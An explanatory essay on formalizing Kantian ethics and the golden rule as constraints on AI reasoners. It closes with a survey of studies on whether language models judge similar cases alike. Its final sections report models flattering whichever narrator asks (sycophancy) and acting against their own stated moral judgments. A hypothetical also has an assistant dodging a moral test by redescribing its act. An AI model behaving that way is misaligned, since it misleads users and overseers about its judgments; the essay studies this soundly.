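In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), J. N. Hooker and Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University try to derive rules for machines without relying on moral intuition. Earlier researchers had trained a machine on ethicists' intuitions, but Hooker and Kim object that ethicists disagree with each other and that their intuitions are probably no more reliable than other people's. They start instead from the Kantian idea that an action, unlike a mere bodily movement, is something a person does for reasons. An action therefore has the form "If these reasons apply, do this", which is easy to program. They call this an action plan.

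In their main example, a thief sees watches on open display in a shop with no guards or cameras. The thief's reasons are C₁, "I would like a new watch", and C₂, "I can get away with stealing one". The act, A, is "I will steal one". The action plan is:

C₁ ∧ C₂ ⇒ A

The arrow ⇒ means that the thief considers the two reasons sufficient to justify the theft. The plan must include every reason the thief relies on. For example, if the thief would hold back when an employee might lose their job, the plan must also include "No employee will lose their job over this."

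Hooker and Kim assume that whether reasons justify an act doesn't depend on who has them. So if the thief takes these reasons to justify stealing, the thief must accept that they justify stealing for anyone who has them. This is close to universalizability, but the next step goes further. The thief must also be able to believe rationally that the reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted on them. This is the generalization principle:

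◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | the agent whose plan we are testing |
| C(a) | All of a's reasons apply to a. |
| A(a) | a does the act. |
| ∧ | and (Gensler's •) |
| ∀x | for every agent x (Gensler's (x)) |
| C(x) ⇒ A(x) | x takes these reasons as justifying the act. |
| P(...) | It is physically possible that ... |
| □ | Rationality requires a to believe that ... |
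| ◇ | a can rationally believe that ... (short for ¬□¬, where ¬ means "not") |

The box and diamond therefore concern rational belief here, whereas in Gensler's system they express logical necessity and possibility. The formula means "a can rationally believe that it is possible for a to have these reasons and do the act while everyone has the same plan." The thief's plan fails this test because if everyone who wanted a watch and could get away with stealing one did so, shops would lock their watches under glass and install security systems, and the thief could no longer get away with it.

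A thief might accept that anyone else with the same reasons would be justified in stealing, but point out that most people won't steal. Hooker and Kim reply that choosing an act for certain reasons means choosing it for everyone who has those reasons. Someone who doubts this can accept universalizability and still reject the generalization principle.

The contradiction is between one of the thief's reasons and what shops would do if everyone acted on those reasons, not between two beliefs or two wishes. Logic alone can't show that shops would react this way, so someone has to supply the facts. In the 2018 version, the human programmer does this, and Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the moral agent. The machine only follows rules, and the programmer may give it only rules that pass the test.

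### Finding the real reasons

An ambulance driver is late for an appointment with the boss and uses the siren to get through traffic, although there is no medical emergency. A plan to do this only when late for an appointment with the boss passes the test, because such appointments are rare and it would barely affect the city if every driver did the same.

Hooker and Kim block this by requiring an action plan to be as general as the agent's reasoning allows. Suppose the driver would also use the siren when late to pick up the children from day care. Then the appointment wasn't the real reason, so the plan is closer to "If it is really important to be on time, and I can get away with using the siren, I will use it." If every driver did that, the city would start monitoring ambulances and the driver would get caught.

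Hare reversed the roles to deal with a thief who kept adding conditions. Hooker and Kim instead remove any condition that makes no difference to what the agent would do. This works against a driver who adds the appointment as an excuse, but not against one who really would misuse the siren only for the boss. The second driver's narrow plan is already as general as it can be, so it passes the test.

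The question is even harder to settle for a machine, because the rule in its program may be as narrow as the driver's excuse and the machine has no further reasons to examine. We have to ask why the programmer wrote the rule, and Hooker and Kim leave it to people to identify the plan.

### Test propositions and evidence

Kim and Hooker developed the method with the business ethicist Thomas Donaldson as an approach to value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. They object to systems that learn values only by observing people, because what people do doesn't establish what they ought to do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racist remarks. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker 2019) also discusses a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching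 pedestrians. It behaved well because those pedestrians did, but on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, therefore give observation a different job. An ethical principle and a rule together yield a test proposition, which has to be true if the rule is ethical. Observation then determines whether the proposition is true. In one of their examples, the rule is for a self-driving ambulance, and the agent a is the person who designs its software:

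| Step | Ambulance example |
|---|---|
| Write the rule. | C(a) ⇒ A(a): if the ambulance can arrive sooner by using its siren and lights, use them. |
| Put C and A into the generalization principle. | ◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x))) |
| State the result in words. | The designer can rationally believe that sirens would still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip where they now save time. |
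| Collect evidence. | Find out whether other drivers would still make way. |
| Reach a verdict. | If most drivers would ignore the sirens, the proposition is false and the rule is unethical. |

The designer could then try a narrower rule, such as using the siren only in emergencies. Ambulances already do this and drivers generally make way for them, so the new rule would probably pass. Passing wouldn't be enough to make the rule ethical, because the generalization principle is only a necessary condition.

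Kim and colleagues suggest that a program could write the test propositions and that machine learning could help determine whether they are true. For the watch theft, they propose asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread stealing. But test propositions usually describe situations that don't exist, so shop owners can only predict their own reactions. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary traffic, where drivers mostly trust sirens, has little direct evidence about what drivers would do if ambulances used sirens all the time.

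Hooker restated the method in a position paper for Nerode and Liu's *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024). A separate program checks the test propositions before the AI system uses its rules, so the system doesn't have to reason about ethics while it is driving. Hooker also argues that logical rules can handle exceptions, contrary to a common worry. If an act is justified only in certain circumstances, those circumstances are among the reasons in C, and the test applies to the act together with its reasons.

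The method requires explicit rules, so Kim and colleagues accept that the part of an AI system that makes ethically relevant decisions must consist of if-then rules, although the system can use machine learning for other tasks. For a system that has only a neural network, they suggest extracting rules that approximate its behaviour. However, two sets of rules can predict the same behaviour but include different reasons for it, and the verdict under the generalization principle can depend on those reasons.

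### How possible is possible?

Kim and colleagues combine the generalization principle with two others. One requires an agent to choose the ethical option that the agent can rationally believe will produce the most overall good. The other requires respect for autonomy, which means not adopting a plan that interferes with someone else's ethical plan without their informed consent. If a's plan is C ⇒ A and b's is C′ ⇒ A′, the two are consistent when:

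◇P(A ∧ A′) ∨ ¬□P(C ∧ C′)

Either a can rationally believe that both people could carry out their acts, or a isn't rationally required to believe that both sets of reasons could apply together. Suppose you step into the road to catch a bus and I pull you back from a car you haven't noticed. Our acts conflict, but your plan was to cross if no car was coming, and mine was to stop you if one was. These conditions can't both hold, so I haven't interfered with your plan.

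In another of their examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows close behind. If the driver doesn't brake, the pedestrian will die or be seriously injured, which is inconsistent with the pedestrian's plans. If the driver does brake, the second car may hit the first. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver should brake, because the driver can rationally believe that the person in the second car might avoid injury, even if this is improbable.

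The watch thief would also pass by this standard. If everyone stole whenever they wanted something on display and could get away with it, most shops would install cameras, and most people could no longer get away with stealing. But it would still be physically possible, however unlikely, that one careless shop remained and that the thief had found it. The thief can therefore rationally believe that the formula inside P(...) describes a possible situation, so the test proposition is true.

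The test condemns the theft only if P means something stronger, such as "would probably happen". The evidence from shop owners would then be relevant, because it concerns how they would probably respond. But in the braking example, a crash might be the more probable outcome, and the verdict could change. Kim and colleagues say they borrow logical notation without giving it a formal semantics, a precise account of when each formula is true. Their formulas therefore don't determine which meaning of P is correct.

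### Acts that defeat their own purpose

Hooker and Kim's test can find a contradiction in any of an agent's reasons. Other formalizations focus on the agent's purpose, following the practical contradiction interpretation of Kant that Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard defend. On this view, a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone followed the maxim. Kant's example of making a false promise to get money fails because such promises would no longer get anyone money.

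On a rival interpretation, a maxim fails only if the act itself would become impossible if everyone acted on the maxim. This might explain what is wrong with false promises, since there would be no practice of promising left. But it has trouble with murder, because people can kill each other whatever everyone else does. On the practical interpretation, a maxim of murder can fail if the murderer kills for the sake of something that universal murder would make insecure.

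*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh 2022) implements the practical interpretation in Isabelle, using the conditional logic that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used for Gewirth's argument. A maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, and a contradiction arises when everyone's following the maxim would prevent the goal. Singh adds the ban on such maxims as an axiom, and users supply the facts as further assumptions. For example, from the assumption that nobody believes a falsehood that everyone tells, Isabelle proves that lying is wrong but joking is permissible, since a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. It also proves that you may lie to a murderer who hides his intentions while looking for his victim, but only because the assumptions are too weak to prove that you may not. Singh compared the system with the logic alone and with Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization on eight tests. These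 included whether obligations can contradict each other, whether they apply to everyone alike, and whether the system can forbid both acts that depend on a convention, such as false promises, and acts that don't, such as murder. Singh's version passed all eight, Kroy's passed two and the logic alone passed none. But Singh chose the tests and checked the system against them while building it, so although the score shows that the system has the properties she wanted, it doesn't show that its verdicts are right.

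### The Formula of the Universal Law Logic

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, objects that earlier systems often judge acts without considering what they are for. A surgeon and an attacker may both cut someone with a knife, and a simple rule against harm would forbid both. Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic evaluates an act together with its purpose, using four main expressions:

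| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Does(a, b) | Agent a does action b. |
| Causes(p, q) | Doing or omitting an action, p, brings about q. |
| Wills(a, q) | Agent a is committed to making q true. |
| For(p, q) | The agent does p in order to achieve q. |

A maxim has the form For(p, q), and "permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" apply to the whole maxim. Six rules connect these expressions:

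1. If p causes q and p happens, q happens.
2. If you will q, you don't will not-q.
3. If p implies q and you will p, you will q.
4. Willing anything at all requires certain facts, such as that you are alive.
5. If you do p for q, you do p and you will q.
6. If you do p for q, p causes q.

Olson justifies the last rule on the grounds that a rational agent who does something for a purpose must take it to be a means to that purpose. But the rule states that the act is a cause, so the logic can't represent the common case of someone acting on a mistaken belief about what will work.

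In Olson's first demonstration, a woman called Karli considers making a false promise to repay Jan in order to get money for travel. To get the universal law, we replace the names with variables:

∀x(Wills(x, x has travel money) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y)))

This means that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone. The variable x covers Karli and anyone else who shares her purpose. Jan appears only in the act, so the law requires only that each of them deceive some person y. Olson's test is whether Karli can will this law and also will her own maxim:

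| Step | What Karli wills | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise. | universal law |
| 2 | Someone makes a false promise. | from 1, because someone else wants travel money |
| 3 | Nobody believes promises to repay. | from 2, because people believe them only if nobody makes false ones |
| 4 | Her false promise doesn't cause her to get the money. | from 3, because a promise works only if the other person believes it |
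| 5 | Her false promise causes her to get the money. | from her maxim, by the sixth rule |

Steps 4 and 5 contradict the second rule, so the maxim is impermissible. The background facts are that someone else wants travel money, that people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones, and that a promise works only if the other person believes it.

However, the proof doesn't need the universal law. By the fifth rule, Karli's own maxim implies that she makes a false promise, which gives step 2 directly, and the rest follows as before. Given these background facts, her maxim is contradictory even if nobody else imitates her. The problem comes from the claim that people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. In reality, one false promise doesn't destroy everyone's trust. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional failures and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and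 "most". If people stopped believing promises only when most were false, Karli's promise alone wouldn't be enough and the proof would need the universal law.

### Murder and refusing to help

In the second demonstration, Karli considers murdering Jan, a rival candidate, in order to be hired over her and hold the job securely. Olson adds that murdering a rival achieves this purpose only if nobody murders you, and that someone else wants to be hired over Karli and hold the job securely. Under the universal law, everyone with this purpose murders their rival, so that person murders Karli. Karli then wills both that murdering Jan gets her a secure job and that it doesn't.

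The universal law is needed this time, since Karli's killing Jan doesn't imply that anyone kills Karli. But the same reasoning would rule out some harmless competition. Suppose Karli gets up at five to be first in a queue, and someone else also wants to be first. Karli's plan works only if nobody else in the queue gets up at five. Under the universal law, the other person gets up at five too, so Karli's early start doesn't achieve its purpose and is impermissible by Olson's rules.

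The third maxim is never to help others, in order to have time for leisure. The background facts are that everyone wants leisure time and nobody can stay alive without others' help. If everyone who wants leisure refuses to help, nobody helps Karli, so by willing the universal law she wills a world in which she isn't alive. But her maxim requires her to will something, which by the fourth rule requires her to be alive.

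Olson derives from this that Karli is obligated to help someone. The definition of obligation keeps the purpose and reverses the act, so she ought to help someone in order to have leisure time. This is an odd result for a logic designed to evaluate purposes, because Kant would hardly count leisure as the right reason for helping people.

Olson also uses the logic to distinguish Kant's two kinds of contradiction. Karli's false promise and murder produce a contradiction in conception, because she wills that her act both does and doesn't cause what she wants. Her refusal to help produces a contradiction in the will, because she wills both the presence and the absence of something that all willing requires. The first kind gives a strict duty not to do the act, while the second gives a looser duty to help some people at some times.

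The formal definitions don't separate the two kinds of contradiction. Olson's logic includes the ordinary rules of first-order logic, under which everything follows from a contradiction. We can therefore derive either kind from the other, so any maxim that meets one definition also meets the other. We could preserve the distinction by considering only the first contradiction in a proof, but then we would have to make sure that no other proof reached the other kind first.

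### Too few facts or too many

The programmer has to give the reasoner its background facts. Olson describes these as common sense and causal knowledge, with no moral content, which is an advantage over listing moral rules. But a maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows from the facts provided, so a false promise will pass if the programmer leaves out how false promises affect trust. To limit the risk of mistakes, Olson adds that a maxim counts as impermissible if the reasoner can't prove it permissible. The reasoner therefore rejects a maxim it hasn't finished checking, but it can still wrongly permit one if its list of facts is incomplete.

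Adding facts can also produce wrong results. Under the third rule, Karli wills whatever follows from her aims and the background facts, so she wills those facts too. Suppose one of them is that she has no travel money. If she decides to earn some by working, she wills both that she has travel money and that she doesn't, so working for the money is impermissible. The same would happen with any purpose she hasn't yet achieved. Olson's demonstrations avoid this problem because they don't include facts about what Karli lacks. To include such facts, the logic would need a way to distinguish what is true now from what Karli wants to be true later.

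### Who writes the maxim

Singh includes circumstances in a maxim, so someone can add irrelevant ones. For example, a maxim of lying for money only if you are called John Doe passes the test, because few people have that name. Olson leaves circumstances out, partly to prevent this. An ambulance driver who uses the siren only in emergencies would therefore have to include the emergency in the purpose, such as getting a dying patient to hospital.

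Leaving out the circumstances doesn't settle how to describe the act. Olson points out that Karli could accurately describe murdering Jan as destroying a collection of cells, but a reasoner given only the consequences of everyone committing murder may find no contradiction under that description. Singh gives an example of a bad description making an innocent act look wrong. Critics of Kant worry that a man who marries a man fails the test, because if all men did so, people would stop having children. Kantians reply that his maxim is to marry the person he loves, which everyone can follow. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing why people marry, which neither Singh's system nor Olson's can infer.

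Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, argues that an AI system can follow Kantian principles without being a moral agent. According to the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, Sanwoolu proposes that transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, could form maxims that take account of the morally important facts. Programmers would then not have to write every maxim by hand. But if a transformer described the murder as destroying cells, Olson's logic would test that description but could not correct it.

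## Golden-rule consistency and Kantian tests as constraints on an artificial reasoner

Kant's tests and the golden rule both involve imagining other people doing what you plan to do. For the golden rule, you imagine one person doing it to you while everyone else carries on as before, whereas for Kant's tests you imagine everyone doing it. Scott Forschler names the two approaches in *Universal practice and universal applicability tests in moral philosophy* (2017). According to its abstract on PhilArchive, people rarely appreciate the logical difference between them.

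### One person at a time or everyone at once

A universal applicability test covers each possible agent separately. A universal practice test covers a world in which all agents act alike.

| Test | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Universal applicability | □∀x C(Mx) | In every possible situation, each person's acting on the maxim meets the criterion. |
| Universal practice | □C(∀x Mx) | Necessarily, everyone's acting on the maxim together meets the criterion. |

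Here Mx means "x acts on the maxim", so M isn't Gensler's "may". C means "... meets the criterion", and each moral theory supplies its own criterion.

The formulas differ only in where ∀x appears. Suppose a town has 1,000 drivers and the maxim is "Drive on the left, to arrive safely". With ∀x inside C, we check only the case in which all 1,000 drivers keep left, and in that case everyone arrives safely. With ∀x outside C, we check each driver in every possible situation, including the one in which the other 999 keep right.

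The golden rule is a universal applicability test. In Gensler's version, ■(F!Axu ⊃ M!Axu), the criterion is your consent, and you apply it to X's act alone. This version is much narrower than the general formula because it covers only acts done to you in situations that exactly match yours. Since F is a complete description, it also fixes what everyone else is doing.

Kant's tests are universal practice tests. A maxim passes one test if a person can conceive of everyone following it, and the other if a person can will that everyone follow it.

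Forschler, in *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, argues that Kant confused universalizability with a test of what happens when everyone follows the same maxim. Kant was looking for a law that binds an agent in any situation, which requires universalizability. But his formula tests a maxim in one unusual situation, where your following it would make everyone else in your world follow it too. Our choices almost never have that effect. Forschler thinks that inferring from this situation to ordinary ones is a form of the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. Hooker and Kim take a similar step in their generalization principle.

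Forschler grants that any maxim that fails Kant's test also fails universal applicability, because a world in which everyone follows the maxim is one of the situations that universal applicability covers. But a maxim that fails Kant's test can still pass Gensler's golden rule, which covers only your actual situation with the roles reversed. Suppose a skipper catches a few fish over the quota to have plenty to sell. If every boat did this, the stock would collapse and nobody would have plenty, so the maxim fails Kant's test. The skipper still passes the golden rule if the other boats are keeping to their quotas and the skipper wouldn't mind one of them taking a few extra fish.

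### Five cases under both tests

The table uses the practical interpretation of Kant, on which a maxim fails if everyone's following it would defeat its purpose.

| Maxim | Gensler's golden rule | Kant's test |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a bicycle when I need one and can't afford it, to get about. | Inconsistent for anyone who objects to the same theft of their own bicycle. | Fails if widespread theft would make bicycles too hard to steal or keep. |
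| Make a false promise to repay, to get a loan. | Inconsistent for anyone who objects to the same deception as a lender. | Fails, because nobody would believe such promises. |
| Never use violence against another human, to promote peace. | Inconsistent for anyone who objects to a bystander letting an attacker hurt them. | Passes. |
| Drive on the left, to arrive safely. | Inconsistent for nearly everyone where other drivers keep right; consistent where they keep left. | Passes everywhere. |
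| Kill Jews, to rid the country of them. | Consistent for a Nazi who wants others to kill him if he turns out to be Jewish. | Passes. |

The two tests usually give the same result for the bicycle theft, but for different reasons. The golden rule depends on how the thief feels about losing a bicycle, and Kant's test depends on how owners would respond to more theft. If bicycles were so plentiful that owners never bothered to lock them, the maxim could pass Kant's test, but a thief who objected to losing their own would still be inconsistent. Conversely, the borrower who sincerely doesn't mind being deceived passes the golden rule but fails Kant's test.

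Forschler's examples, the pacifist's maxim and the left-hand driver's, both pass Kant's test because they work perfectly when everyone follows them. If everyone were a pacifist, there would be nobody to fight, but in a world with aggressors, a pacifist who could stop an attack stands by and the victim suffers. The golden rule requires the pacifist to consider the victim as well as the attacker. Some pacifists pass because they would sincerely accept a bystander's refusal to defend them, while others find that they expect more from bystanders than they are prepared to do themselves.

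Forschler's third example of this kind is the maxim of dividing the help that people need by the number of people able to give it, and giving exactly your share. Suppose flood victims need 1,000 meals and 100 people can cook, so each cook owes ten. If all 100 cook, the victims get all the meals they need. If only five turn up and each stops at ten, they get 50. The maxim passes Kant's test in both cases because the test doesn't account for the people who stay at home.

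Kantians have told Forschler that nobody really holds such maxims, and that a sane driver's maxim is to follow the local convention. Forschler agrees about the sane driver, but replies that Kant's test permits both maxims and so can't explain why the sane one is better. The Kantian objection is even weaker for a machine. We can usually assume that a human driver who keeps left has a deeper aim of fitting in with other traffic, but a car's software may contain the rule "keep left" without any such aim.

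The Nazi in the last row is Gensler's Adolph. He passes Kant's test because his purpose would succeed sooner if everyone shared it, and because he isn't Jewish and so would survive. According to Forschler, Korsgaard admits that the practical interpretation has difficulty with bad maxims whose purpose could still be achieved if everyone acted on them.

One remedy is to have Adolph imagine being Jewish and then apply Olson's rule that willing anything requires being alive. Adolph would then fail the test, whatever he consents to. But someone who kills an attacker in self-defence would also fail, since they too would have to imagine a position in which they are dead.

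Forschler prefers to test the more general maxims behind a particular one, and thinks this strengthens both the golden rule and Kant's test. Adolph's killing may rest on a maxim of forcing his ideal on people who reject it, and he probably objects to others doing that to him. But he could reply that only people with the right ideal may use force, and that he would accept force from them.

### What a machine would need

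To apply the golden rule, a machine needs a description of its act, a list of the people the act affects, and its own moral judgments and wishes about the same treatment. It doesn't have to predict how society would change, because the test assumes everyone else behaves as they actually do. To apply Kant's tests, the machine needs a maxim and a causal model of what would happen if everyone followed that maxim. As Olson stresses, it doesn't have to consider what it would want others to do.

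The machine also needs a standard for how bad the result of universal action has to be. Forschler shows that "impossible" is not an adequate standard, using the maxim of rolling six dice every morning and killing someone, if there is some advantage in it, whenever all six dice come up six. The chance of that roll is 1 in 46,656. If everyone in a country of about 47 million people followed this maxim, there could be 1,000 killings a day, yet any given follower could still achieve their ends. Forschler proposes counting a maxim as irrational to the degree that others' following it makes our rational ends less likely to succeed. This requires probabilities, which none of the Kantian logics in the previous section contain.

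The golden rule handles the dice case more easily. When the dice come up six, the killer has to consent to someone killing him after the same throw.

A full universal applicability test would require more predictions from a machine than Kant's test or the golden rule. To test "Drive on the left" in the town with 1,000 drivers, the machine would have to predict what happens when any number of the other drivers keep left, from none to 999. Kant's test requires a prediction only for the case where all 999 keep left, and the golden rule requires one only for the number who actually do.

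### A reasoner without wishes

Suppose an AI assistant is about to read the private messages of its user's colleague to find a free hour for a meeting. The golden rule requires it to consent to someone reading its own private messages in the same situation. But the assistant may have no wishes about privacy or about how others treat it in general. Gensler's formula forbids doing something to X without accepting "X may do this to me", so an assistant with no attitude to the reversed case breaks the rule whenever it acts on anyone. It can then comply by accepting the permission, which conflicts with none of its wishes, and it could do the same for any other act.

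An assistant's moral beliefs might stop it from giving this permission. In Gensler's logic, consenting to an act commits you to believing that the act is all right, so an assistant that thinks it wrong to read people's private messages can't consistently consent. But then the constraint comes from its moral beliefs, and the golden rule only requires it to apply them evenly and act on them. The rule constrains people more, because their wishes give them reason to reconsider their moral beliefs, as the creditor's hatred of prison did in Hare's example.

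Having the assistant imagine the colleague's wishes isn't enough either, because it can know that it would want privacy if it were the colleague without wanting anything now. Hare's principle of conditional reflection would supply the missing preference, and a designer could program the assistant to adopt a matching preference whenever it learns of someone else's. The designer would have to justify choosing the principle, but wouldn't have to show that it is a truth about knowledge. If the assistant could not have been in the colleague's place, the golden rule is trivially satisfied, as it is when someone steps on a stone.

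A reasoner may not need feelings to have something that plays the part of a wish. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. *More Than Opinions* (2025) mentions simulations in which agents may not ask for a bigger share than they would accept another player taking. Let p be an agent's offer and q the smallest offer it would accept as responder. The constraint is:

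p ≥ q

With 10 units to divide, an agent that rejects anything below 4 has to offer at least 4. This is a golden rule for agents whose only "wish" is a number. It has the same weakness as Gensler's, since an agent willing to accept 0 may offer 0. Playing both roles doesn't by itself make agents fair. The paper also describes work in which agents that played both roles made low offers, while those that kept to one role offered about 45 percent.

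Designers could also adapt Gensler's variant in which you imagine your daughter as the victim, by putting the assistant's user in her place. If the assistant objects to anyone reading its user's private messages in the same situation, it can't consistently read a colleague's. This works even if the assistant cares only about its user. However, it will object only to the kinds of harm its designers have disposed it to protect the user from, so the test will miss any they overlooked.

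Another substitute is the affected person's wishes, as in "Do A to X only if X consents." The assistant can ask the colleague directly, without having to imagine anything. But this gives everyone affected a veto, so an assistant would need the fraudster's consent to block a fraudulent payment, just as the judge would need the criminal's. If the designers instead let the assistant weigh wishes by their strength, counting everyone affected, they have given it Hare's utilitarianism.

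The last candidates are the designers. We can let u be a designer and A the act of having the assistant read someone's messages. The designer then has to consent to someone else's assistant reading the designer's own messages in the same situation. Gensler's proof applies unchanged, since designers have beliefs and wishes. Hooker and Kim also treat the programmer as the moral agent. But a designer who doesn't mind surveillance could consistently build an assistant that watches everyone. Designers also have to judge types of acts in advance, so they can't consider everything about the situation in which the assistant will act.

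Kant's tests mostly avoid these problems, because a machine can have a purpose without caring how others treat it. The exception is the maxim of never helping anyone, which fails in Olson's logic because people can't stay alive without help. An AI system currently depends on people to maintain its hardware, so a similar argument could apply to it. If it could keep itself running, it could refuse to help anyone and still pass the test.

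### Evading the tests by redescribing the act

Irrelevant details can weaken Kant's test, as in Singh's John Doe example, but they don't weaken the golden rule, because they carry over to the reversed case, in which someone called John Doe lies to you.

Adding circumstances to a maxim can also make it fail. Suppose the left-hand driver's maxim is "When most drivers keep right, I will drive on the left." If all drivers acted on this maxim, most would no longer keep right, so it fails Hooker and Kim's test. That seems correct, but the harmless maxim "When most people drive to work at eight, I will leave at seven to avoid the traffic" fails for the same reason.

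Korsgaard argues that Kant's test leads people to add sensible qualifications to harmless maxims until the maxims pass. Barbara Herman objects that free riders could use the same method. Forschler accepts Korsgaard's point about harmless maxims that fail, but adds that the test gives people no reason to revise a harmful maxim that already passes, such as absolute pacifism.

Leaving out details can defeat either test. Gensler's complete description rules this out in theory, but a machine has to work with a finite one. If the assistant describes reading the colleague's messages as "processing text", the reversed case is someone processing the assistant's text, and the assistant would have no reason to object even if it valued privacy. Kant's test would likewise apply to a world in which everyone processes text.

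A machine might make such mistakes without trying to cheat. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) reports that language-model agents explain failures differently depending on their role, much as people tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. An agent with this bias might attribute its own missed deadline to a heavy workload and another agent's to carelessness. It would then have no reason to treat the two cases as similar.

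A reasoner can pass the golden rule by changing its wishes instead of its act, a weakness that Kant's tests don't share. People can change their wishes only to a limited extent, but developers can retrain a model until it no longer objects to anything.

### Do language models judge similar cases alike?

Swapping names and pronouns is the strictest test of universalizability, because they don't describe universal properties. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, took 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard". They wrote 27 versions of each, differing only in pronoun, number, gender or name, and had nine language models label all 14,850 sentences as fair or unfair.

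Grok 4 Fast Reasoning was the most accurate model. It was 19.6 percent more likely to label a sentence fair when the subject was a single non-binary person in the third person, and 22.9 percent more likely to label it unfair when the sentence addressed several men as "you". Its labels matched the dataset's 77.1 percent of the time for first-person sentences, 76.8 percent for third-person ones and 73.9 percent for second-person ones.

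Not all of this is inconsistency. Being a man is a universal property in Gensler's sense, so a model that always judged men more harshly would be prejudiced but could still satisfy universalizability. A judgment that changes when "I" is replaced with "you" is harder to excuse, unless the model takes "you" to mean itself.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used longer cases. They collected 2,939 posts from a forum on the website Reddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model rewrote the posts while keeping the conflict the same, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B decided who was at fault. In a smaller sample, the researchers kept the posts as they were and changed only how they asked for the verdict.

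| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same text again) | 8.3% |
| A sentence removed, or a trivial detail changed or added | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| A different point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message, where developers set up a model | 22.5% |
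| No request for a verdict | 55.0% |

On average, irrelevant details made no more difference than asking again, though GPT-4.1 changed 3.9 percent of its verdicts on the same text and 7.3 percent after a trivial edit. Point of view mattered much more. When the post described the narrator as "the main person" instead of "I", 27.3 percent of verdicts changed. The rewritten account leaves out the same things as the original, so even a reasonable suspicion that narrators omit what makes them look bad doesn't justify a different verdict. The 55 percent figure is less reliable than the others, because another model had to work out the verdict from free-form advice.

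In the version closest to a role reversal, both sides of a conflict ask for a verdict. For *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) took 1,000 conflicts from the same forum in which readers had cleared the person who posted, and paired each post with a version told by the other party. For instance, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother describes a much-needed night out with colleagues. The models could answer only that the narrator was or wasn't at fault. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators when used through the developers' programming interface and through the public chat website.

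| Model | Programming interface | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Little of this is due to chance. When Klem and Peters ran each pair three times on the chat websites, 91.4 percent of the results were the same every time. The difference between the columns also means that the consistency of a model's moral judgments depends partly on the product around it.

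Clearing both narrators isn't always a contradiction. The two permitted answers leave no other way to give the verdict that nobody was at fault. The two accounts also describe the conflict differently, so a model could be responding to what each narrator chose to mention. The study doesn't count cases in which a model blames both narrators.

A language model's moral judgment of an act can depend on who is asking, even when that person has no part in the act. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite rated the wrongness of acts for users with different roles, such as judge, lobbyist and debt collector. The role accounted for more than about 14 percent of the variation in each model's ratings of every act, except Gemini's ratings of killing, where it accounted for 10.6 percent. But ratings of the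 gravest acts varied little, because both models rated those acts harshly for every user. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moral judgments also shift with the language of the prompt.

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick judge a dilemma from outside, then as if they were its narrator, and then as if they were the narrator's opponent. Taking a first-person perspective substantially changed their verdicts. Universalizability forbids this kind of partiality, but the models were only judging a conflict between other people, not anything they had done themselves.

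### Consistent answers and consistent conduct

A model could give the same verdict on every version of a case and then act against it. In Gensler's terms, its answers would be impartial but it would lack conscientiousness. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures this gap between judgment and action. For each scenario, a model first judges as an observer what would be right. It then faces the same scenario as the agent, and the researchers record what it does. They conclude that post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, determines whether a model acts on its own judgment.

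The gap could have two causes. A model might judge an act wrong for anyone, itself included, and do it anyway. Or it might judge the act wrong for others but permissible for itself, which violates universalizability. To tell these apart, researchers would also have to ask the model, as the agent, whether its own act is permissible.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people. Both groups filled in a questionnaire about their values and then made decisions in concrete situations. In both groups, stated values matched decisions only weakly. So a developer can't establish how a model will act by asking what it values, and a golden-rule check that relies on a model's own report of what it consents to has the same problem.

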